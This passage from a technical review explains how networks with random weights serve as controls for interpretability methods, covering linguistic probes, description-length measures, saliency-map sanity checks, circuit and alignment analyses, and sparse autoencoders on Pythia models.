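A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than a probe on random weights. But it is worse at recognising individual words, so it probably relies less on memorised tags and more on grammatical information in the layer.

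Training made a clearer difference on a task that depends on relations between words. When the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, it scored 79.9% on the untrained LSTM and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. This gap is visible without adjusting for memorising, so the untrained network is a sufficient control here.

A weakness of selectivity is that it depends on the network's activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it, but the probe still has to recognise the words from the activations. In the table, the same kind of probe scores anywhere from 65% to 76% on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a sharper example with a method that reads properties out of a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. It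 would rank worst by selectivity among the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that a representation can itself carry the information a control task requires, even when the labels are random. A high score on random tags may therefore mean that the probe memorises easily or that the network keeps words easy to recognise.

Researchers now design control tasks around the shortcuts they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch it into the model. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a vector's position. One control shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position, which leaves the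 probe only that shortcut to learn. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Measuring the probe's effort in bits

Zhang and Bowman saw large differences only after they reduced the probe's data, and Hewitt and Liang only after they reduced its size. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced these manual adjustments with one measure. It supposes that a sender has the activations and their labels, while a receiver has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe that predicts them.

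Their simpler version, the online code, never sends the probe. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any prediction. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With *K* possible labels, and blocks that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total length is

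$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples gives to the next block's labels *y*, given their activations *x*. A probe that learns quickly makes good predictions from early on and keeps the total short. One that needs most of the data before it predicts well has already paid for many poorly compressed labels.

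Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags. Sending the roughly 950,000 labels without any prediction would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

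At the first layer, the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. With the word vectors, accuracy is higher for the random tags, because each word has exactly one random tag while its real tag can depend on context. The real tags still take fewer bits because words with similar vectors often share a part of speech, so the probe doesn't have to learn every word separately.

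A second version of the measure, the variational code, directly counts the bits the sender needs to specify the probe's weights at the required precision. It gave 85 kilobits for real tags at the first layer and 470 for random ones, close to the online result. Voita and Titov conclude that learning from few examples and succeeding with a small probe both reflect strong regularity in the data. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a probe of this kind.

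The same measure suits comparisons with untrained networks. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the best trained LSTM's accuracy hardly depended on the amount of data, while the untrained one's rose by 19 points between 1% and 100% of the data. The final accuracies were close, but an online code would be longer for the untrained network because the probe predicted its labels badly when there was less data.

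### Whether the probe can be too good

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the search for weak or selective probes. They argued that if probing is meant to measure how much information the activations contain about a property, it should estimate mutual information. Any probe gives only a lower bound on this quantity, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. They called the distinction between activations that encode a property and a probe that has merely learned it a "false dichotomy", because a probe can learn to predict the property from the activations only if the activations contain information about it.

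The argument undermines probing too. By the data processing inequality, activations can't contain more information about a property than the sentence they came from. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that a language model never gives two different words in context exactly the same activation vector. Under that assumption, the activations determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information as it does, whatever the model has learned.

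They proposed comparing the activations *R* with a reduced version **c**(*R*) that keeps, for example, only the identity of the word and drops its context. For a property *T*, the gain is

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,\mathbf{c}) = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R)).$$

This measures what the context adds. For parts of speech, the estimates for the language model BERT were higher than for the word-only control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they were higher in every language tested, but by at most 12%. As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, the gain reflects the tasks more than BERT, because it shows how much a word's role depends on the surrounding sentence.

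The objection is correct about mutual information, and it applies equally to untrained networks. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that a randomly initialised transformer also gives different prompts different activations. A trained and an untrained transformer would then contain the same information about every property of the text, so the difference in mutual information would always be zero.

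Probing makes sense instead as a measure of how easily information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a more formal definition of this ease, and Voita and Titov provide one based on the length of a code for the labels. They accept that a short code requires high mutual information, but add that a good representation must also allow a simple rule for predicting the labels. Xu and colleagues similarly define usable information by fixing in advance the family of models that may extract it.

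On this account, the gap between a trained and an untrained network should shrink as the probe becomes more powerful, and it does. In Hewitt and Liang's search for grammatical dependencies, ELMo's first layer was 9.8 points ahead of the untrained LSTM with the simplest probe and 6.0 points ahead with a more powerful one. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, giving the probe more training data also narrowed the gap. A claim that training made a property easier to read therefore has to specify the probe and how much data it had. Using the most powerful probe available, as Pimentel and colleagues advise, would hide the difference that the untrained network is meant to reveal.

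### Three tests against 100 random networks

Most of these comparisons used one or a few untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used 100 for each of three properties, so it could check whether the trained network's score lay outside the range that random weights produce. (The title refers to a neuroscience study of 2009, in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon.)

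The first experiment tested whether BERT represents the sentiment of film reviews. For each layer, a linear probe received the average activation vector of a sentence and predicted whether the sentence was favourable. The probes used 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is used to test a probe trained on the rest. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none of their results were statistically distinguishable from those for the 100 randomly reinitialised copies.

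Random copies can do well here because sentiment often depends on single words. A random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and the average over a sentence still reflects which words it contains. Training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment, since the later layers showed a rising trend relative to the random networks, and 1,000 sentences could easily be too few to reveal a modest difference. But above-chance accuracy was clearly not evidence of learning, because random copies could achieve it too.

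In the second experiment, probes predicted each word's part of speech from its activations, using 500 sentences. Probes on BERT were most accurate in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. They did much better than guessing the most common tag, but their advantage over probes on the random networks was much smaller, and it was significant only in the middle layers. Zhang and Bowman's results would suggest a larger advantage, since their untrained LSTM fell far behind with about as few sentences. The two experiments used different networks, texts and probes, so they can't show which of these caused the discrepancy.

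*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information can already be read linearly from the word embeddings and is still present after random layers. The paper's quantity of interest is the increment, which is the trained network's score minus the random network's. Comparing the trained network's score with guessing mixes what the network computes with what was already in its input.

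In the third experiment, the trained network clearly outperformed the controls. The experiment repeated a test that researchers had used to argue that language models learn a map of the world. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. It was scored by *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. This time the 100 controls kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the transformer blocks.

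The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones at first, and the gap widened in the final layers to about 25 standard deviations. That makes chance an implausible explanation, though the figure is so large partly because the random networks' scores varied little.

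Because the controls kept the trained embeddings, the increment measures what the blocks contribute and excludes what training had already put into the embeddings. But part of the increment may come from trained blocks preserving information that random blocks lose. If the trained blocks passed on the embeddings' 0.45 unchanged, they would score 0.07 higher than the random ones without having computed anything new about geography. To show that the blocks improve the map, their score has to exceed those of both the embeddings and the random network. Even then, the probe would show only that the coordinates had become easier to read. The model might never use them, since probes can also detect properties that don't affect a network's output.

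## Untrained networks as a control for attribution maps and causal explanations

Attribution maps and causal methods, unlike probes, are meant to show what affects a network's output. An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. Causal methods change some of the activations and check whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts. Both can give convincing results on networks with random weights.

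### How a gradient map works

An image classifier computes a score for each class. The simplest attribution map is the gradient of one class's score with respect to the picture, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes this gradient as it does in training, except that it starts from the class score instead of the error and continues back to the pixels.

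The two-unit layer from the first section has inputs 2, 1 and 3. If the class score is twice the first unit's activation plus five times the second's, only the first unit contributes to the gradient, because the second unit's ReLU is inactive. The first unit has weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2, so the gradient of the score with respect to the inputs is 2 × (0.5, −1, 0.2) = (1, −2, 0.4).

Many other methods modify this calculation. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient while the picture *x* fades in from a baseline *b*, usually all zeros, and then multiplies by the difference between them. The score of pixel *i* is

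$$E_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(b + t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the class score for that pixel and *t* is how far the picture has faded in. In a plain ReLU network with zero biases and a zero baseline, fading the picture in doesn't change which units are active, so this gives the same map as gradient × input.

### Randomising a network from the top

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. If replacing the learned weights with random numbers barely changes the map a method produces, that map can't help anyone find faults in the trained network.

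Their largest test used Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier. They re-randomised it in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input, and computed a new map after each step. They also re-randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others trained, and repeated the tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

They compared the maps before and after using three measures. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the pixels keep their order of importance, and they computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two images. The third measure compares the directions of edges.

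| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | – | Passed |
| GradCAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's channels, weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages over faded copies, then multiplies by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Also blocks negative signals at every ReLU on the way back | Failed |
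| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Failed |

The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when every weight was random. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

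Whether a method passes also depends on the similarity measure used. GradCAM passed overall, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were about as high as those of the two methods that failed.

The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. Suppose 80% of a picture's pixels are exactly zero, as in a typical handwritten digit, and the rest are equally bright. Multiplying this picture by each of two unrelated lists of random numbers centred on zero gives two maps. Their rank correlation averages zero if the signs are kept, but is about 0.98 if absolute values are used, because both maps are zero in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random vectors in this way and confirmed that the input's structure dominates the result.

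An earlier workshop paper from the same group found that untrained and trained networks give similar maps. It conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps, and that the architecture acts as a strong prior on those features before any training. The later paper illustrates this with a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across the image, then a ReLU, and then sums the activations. In an evenly lit region, neighbouring units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some units are active and others aren't, so the gradient changes. The map therefore traces edges for almost any random filter.

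An edge detector uses no network, yet its output looks strikingly similar to some attribution maps. This is a good reason not to judge a map by whether it highlights the right object. A map that doesn't depend on the weights might still reveal something about the architecture, but Adebayo and colleagues advise using such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested networks trained on randomly shuffled labels to over 95% accuracy on the training pictures. Such a network is trained, but it has memorised the labels rather than learned what the objects look like. Its gradient and GradCAM maps differed considerably from those of a network trained on the true labels, while Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class.

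### Whether the task explains the result

A random network and a trained one may have similar maps because both actually respond to the same part of the image. For example, a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map might highlight it for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds the test. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to compare the maps.

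They propose averaging the difference between trained and untrained maps over several tasks. Let $S(x;M_t)$ be the map for picture *x* from a network trained on task *t*, and $S(x;M')$ the map from an untrained network. The effect of training on the map is then

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\right)\Pr(T=t \mid X=x).$$

To find tasks where the correct map should change, Yona and Greenfeld blanked the lower half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. On an ordinary digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from the untrained network's. They then added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Each network's map highlighted the object it was trained to identify.

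Another experiment paired photographs from two groups of five classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from the first group determined the label. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and its maps highlighted the espresso. Maps from an untrained network highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed equally well in these experiments.

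This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on learned weights. But the evidence is example maps, not similarity scores, so it doesn't show how strong the dependence is. The original result still holds for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Someone debugging a classifier on such photographs would get almost the same map from a network with random weights, whatever the reason for the similarity.

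Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but worry that the corrected test may be too easy to pass, since a clear difference on one suitable task is enough. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise treats a failure as evidence about a particular combination of method, network and task, not as proof that the method generally ignores weights.

### Noise and strong channels

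Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, questioned whether the size of the change indicates anything about a map's quality. They compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which replaces the regions a map ranks highest with blurred copies and measures how far the class score falls. A larger fall suggests that the map highlights regions the network was using.

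The two tests gave nearly opposite rankings. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did poorly under randomisation but clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients under occlusion. LRP distributes the class score backwards through the network according to each input's contribution.

Part of the discrepancy comes from noise. For two maps *A* and *B*, SSIM contains the factor

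$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score on the randomisation test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks also resemble noise, which gives plain gradient maps an advantage.

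The other part comes from the order of randomisation. When only the upper layers are randomised, the lower ones keep their learned weights. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a correct map must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers above the twelfth in a trained VGG-16 network. LRP maps still gave little weight to grass and the surface of a lake, and they still highlighted many of the same outlines.

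Random layers also tend to preserve which activations matter most. In the derivation of the He rule, a unit with random weights has a pre-activation variance of $\mathrm{Var}[w]\sum_j x_j^2$. Each incoming activation contributes in proportion to its square, so an activation ten times larger than another contributes a hundred times as much variance. The weight variance multiplies every contribution equally, so it doesn't affect these proportions.

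Binder and colleagues express this as a probability. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, but the activations in one group are ten times larger. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is only about 3%. With a hundred times as many weak activations as strong ones, the probability rises to 25%. Channels that the trained lower layers activate strongly are therefore likely to dominate the random layers above as well, unless weak channels greatly outnumber them.

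This theorem covers a single unit, and its consequences for maps apply to methods that depend on the size of the activations, such as gradient × input and some forms of LRP. It doesn't explain why plain gradients change so much. It also can't fully explain the failure of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when all the layers were random and no learned channels remained.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. An attribution method whose map changed a lot would therefore be less accurate than one whose map hardly changed.

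Binder and colleagues re-randomised layers with the He rule, while *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) used the Xavier rule. In a plain ReLU network with zero biases in the random layers, the choice of rule only scales the gradient map by a constant, and normalising the maps before comparing them removes this difference.

Occlusion has weaknesses too. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring creates unnatural pictures and that different ways of hiding a region give different results. A map that always highlights the main object could also do well on an occlusion test, because a trained classifier usually relies on that object. Guided Backpropagation may therefore point to useful regions in ordinary photographs without revealing much about the particular network. Binder and colleagues still accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no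 check of whether the weights affect a map at all, but they object to using it to rank methods that pass.

### Revised versions of the test

One response, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), modified the attribution methods gradient × input and LRP so that the outline of the original picture largely disappears when the network's weights are randomised. But Binder and colleagues' results suggest that some of that outline may belong in a correct map when the lower layers are still trained.

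Other researchers changed the test. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two versions. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The other avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, gives the second score as

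$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(\Phi(x,f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x,f))}{\xi(\Phi(x,f))},$$

where Φ is the map, *f* the trained network, $f_R$ the randomised one and ξ a measure of complexity. A method that returned pure noise for both networks would now score about zero, as would an edge detector. The score assumes that a trained network's map should be simpler than a random one's, which may not be true if the trained network really uses many scattered details.

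Randomising from the bottom up is another option. It removes the strongly activated features first, which is why Binder and colleagues suggested it might be more realistic. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists both orders among the common procedures.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Attribution maps describe inputs, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm inside a network. One approach is to find a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces its behaviour on its own, and then work out what each part does. Researchers usually speak of "the" circuit for a task, which implies that there is only one.

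Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

The number of interpretations grows quickly because a single unit can be read as computing different logical operations. Suppose a unit gives 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if activations above 0.2 count as true, and AND if the threshold is 0.7. Both descriptions are correct, and the same choice arises at the next unit.

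Widening the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

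Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in randomly initialised networks that happened to compute a logical operation, though they mention this only briefly and give no counts. These networks do compute the operation, so a circuit found in one isn't necessarily a false discovery. But the result means that finding one or more perfect circuits in a network is no evidence that training built them.

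*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes such ambiguity in causal methods to overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. In the XOR network, keeping only the units in one circuit preserves the output, and so does keeping only the units in another. More selective interventions could help separate the mechanisms. How severe the problem is in large language models, where nobody can list all the circuits, remains unclear.

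### Aligning a random language model with an algorithm

Another causal approach starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. For example, the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses this variable. Researchers run the network on the mango prompt and on a second prompt in which the first person named does the giving. They then insert the part of the second prompt's activations that supposedly holds the variable into the run on the mango prompt. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm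 predicts.

The variable may be spread over many units, so researchers train an alignment map that converts the activations into new coordinates, a few of which should hold the variable. They swap those coordinates, then use the map's inverse to convert the result back into ordinary activations. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens when the map can be an invertible neural network instead.

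They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening at the middle layer. With a flexible map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% accuracy, though none could do the task. The two smallest models couldn't do it even after training, but flexible maps still aligned them with the algorithm, less accurately than before training. In a small network for comparing pairs of vectors, the most flexible maps reached more than 80% accuracy with random weights, on a task with only two possible answers.

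The map can do this because it learns most of the task itself, from correct answers that the algorithm supplies during training. The random layers below give different prompts different activation vectors, as Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also implies, so the map can compute the names and who is giving. It can store who is giving in the coordinates to be swapped and the names in the others. After the swap, the inverse map only has to produce an activation vector that makes the random layers above favour the correct name. Those layers don't need to have learned anything about names or giving, provided that some activation vector leads to each answer.

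If no coordinates are swapped, the inverse map has to return the original activations, so the random model's ordinary answers remain wrong. But a combination of coordinates from two prompts usually corresponds to an activation vector that neither prompt produces, and the map can be chosen so that this vector leads to the right answer. An intervention can therefore succeed in a model that otherwise fails the task.

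Sutter and colleagues also prove that any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that meets certain conditions. The network must keep all inputs distinct at every layer, every output must be reachable from each layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The network must also already solve the task, which rules out the random models in the experiments. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the 100% score of those models, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the perfect map. Flexible maps reached only about 50% for an algorithm that had to copy its first input, probably because they weren't powerful enough.

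These results make a high score from a very flexible map poor evidence that a trained language model implements a proposed algorithm, but they don't show that trained models lack these algorithms. Very flexible maps can also erase differences that seemed informative. In the network trained to compare vectors, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at the first, which would suggest that the relevant variables are in the earlier layer. The difference disappeared with flexible maps.

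Linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model's ability more closely. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and linear maps came close to perfect alignment only when training was complete. Small non-linear maps also needed a partly trained model to score well, while the largest worked almost perfectly even before training. As with probes, how complex a map must be to score well may therefore be a better indicator of training than the best score any map can reach. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

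Testing a map on new names is a stricter check of what it has learned. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, and its accuracy was low. A map that had learned a general variable for who is giving should have worked on both sets.

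## Untrained networks as a control for sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes and alignment maps, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It learns to rebuild a network's activations from a few active units out of a large set, and researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept. There can be tens of thousands of units, so researchers usually use a language model to find out what they respond to. The resulting interpretability scores can be nearly as good for a network with random weights as for a trained one.

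### How an SAE is trained

A language model's units are often hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a unit in a one-layer transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network gives each feature of the text its own direction in activation space and so represents more features than it has units. This can work if only a few features are present at a time.

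An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a longer list of unit activations **f**, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the original vector:

$$\mathbf{f} = \max\big(0,\; W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction, of length 1, that belongs to one SAE unit. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total activation:

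$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

Suppose three SAE units have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector to rebuild is (3, 4). The first two units can rebuild it together with activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5. Both solutions are exact, but the penalty is lower for the one with a single active unit.

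Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs to reconstruct the activations of a 512-unit layer, and mostly studied one with 4,096 units. They trained it on 8 billion activation vectors, starting from weights set by PyTorch's default version of Kaiming initialisation. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, replace the penalty with a fixed limit by keeping the *k* largest unit activations and setting the rest to zero.

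### How a language model scores the units

In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that strongly activate an SAE unit and writes a short explanation, such as "adjectives describing size". The same model or another one then uses the explanation to predict where the unit is active in other passages.

Researchers can score these predictions in several ways. In simulation scoring, a model predicts the unit's activation at every token, and researchers correlate the predictions with the real activations. Fuzzing takes less compute. Researchers mark tokens in a set of passages, and the model has to identify the passages in which the marked tokens activated the unit. In detection scoring, the model only decides whether a passage activates the unit.

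Fuzzing results are usually reported as an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. A high score means a short description predicts when the unit is active. A unit can score high even if the network doesn't use its direction for anything, or if the concept is no more complicated than a single word.

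### Scores for trained and random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used TopK SAEs with 64 times as many units as the residual stream's width, and allowed 32 of them to be active at a time. Each SAE learned from 100 million tokens of text. For every model and layer they studied, they compared five variants of the network:

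| Variant | Token embeddings | Other weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | Pythia's saved initial values | Pythia's saved initial values |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Gaussian, matched to the trained values | Gaussian, matched to the trained values |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Gaussian, matched to the trained values |
| Gaussian input | A fresh random vector at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

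"Matched" means that each new weight matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaced. The variant that excluded the embeddings also kept the trained unembedding.

Heap and colleagues drew 100 random units from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain and score them. The fuzzing scores of the trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to those of the Gaussian-input variant. Detection scoring gave similar results, and so did SAEs trained on ten times as much text. Scores rose with model size in both the trained Pythia models and the random variants, so the increase doesn't show that larger models have learned clearer concepts.

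The Gaussian-input variant was an easy baseline to beat. It gives a word a new random embedding each time the word occurs, so the activations have no consistent connection with the text and no explanation in terms of words could predict them. A low score for this variant confirms that the scoring procedure can detect a complete lack of meaning, but any network that gives the same token a similar activation vector each time should score higher.

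SAE quality measures that don't involve explanations were also broadly similar for trained and random networks, including explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Another common measure is how much a language model's predictions worsen when the SAE's output replaces the real activations, but it isn't useful here because a random network's predictions are very poor either way.

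The two re-randomised variants came closer to the trained network than the step-0 variant did, especially in the total activation of the SAE units in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because training changes the size of the weights and their re-randomisation preserved the trained sizes. Total activation depends on the scale of the signal, so it can differ between networks even if the units respond to the same things.

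Heap and colleagues also tested whether the interpretability score could detect a poor SAE. For the Pythia model with a billion parameters, they trained an SAE with only twice as many units as the residual stream's width and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs, but its interpretability scores were similar. Too little training did lower the scores. SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored slightly lower in the earliest layers, and their scores fell sharply in later ones.

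### Units that respond to one token

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' units were simpler, and measured this with the spread of each unit's activity over the vocabulary. If a fraction $p_v$ of a unit's total activation, in the passages that activate it most, falls on token *v*, the entropy of the distribution is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

It is 0 bits for a unit that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight.

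In the trained networks, the entropy increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent concepts that many different words can express. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not increase. The Gaussian-input variant had high entropy in every layer because its units responded to no token in particular, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstract concepts.

Plotting entropy against the interpretability score separated the networks better. In the random versions of the largest model, units that responded to a wider range of tokens tended to have worse explanations. The trained network also had units that responded to many tokens but had good explanations. The Gaussian-input variant had only units with high entropy and low scores.

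In the largest model, one unit from a re-randomised network responded to the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A unit from the step-0 network responded to "trainers", meaning tennis coaches in one passage and sports shoes in another. In the trained network, a unit in layer 8 responded to phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", but the first layer also had a unit for the token "Security", so single-token units are not unique to random networks.

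SAEs can easily find such units in random layers. Every position in a text contains exactly one token, so even with random embeddings, each position starts as one of about 50,000 directions. An SAE with enough units could rebuild these vectors with one unit per token. The SAEs had 32,768 units for the 70-million-parameter model, too few for the whole vocabulary, but 262,144 for the largest model. Later random layers mix in other tokens through attention, but the feed-forward blocks apply the same function to each position, so a token's identity still strongly influences its activation vector.

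This was also the main response from researchers who work on SAEs. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper, a commenter pointed out that units that respond to a single token are the easiest to explain, because "active on this word" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. All three random units the commenter had looked at in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Another commenter, citing replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, considered the results valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. Leo Gao, who had developed TopK SAEs for language models with colleagues, also blamed the evaluation methods and bet that units from random networks would turn out to be of much lower quality.

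The entropy results support this explanation. They also suggest that learning more abstract concepts could lower a trained network's average score, since these concepts are harder to describe. In the largest model, the trained network's scores did appear to fall in later layers. But the average score still isn't evidence of learning, because you can't tell from it alone whether it comes from abstract concepts or from a list of words.

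One objection is weaker. The first commenter had found an SAE unit that responded to a token's position in the text and asserted that no SAE trained on a random transformer would have one, but described no test of this. In models with position embeddings, such as GPT-2, random layers would also preserve some information about position, so an SAE might be able to find it.

### From the first version to the final one

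Heap and colleagues narrowed their conclusions between the January 2025 version and the final one. At first they made a claim about SAEs themselves, writing that SAEs do not always distinguish trained from random networks, "suggesting they provide limited insights into the computational structure" that a model has learned.

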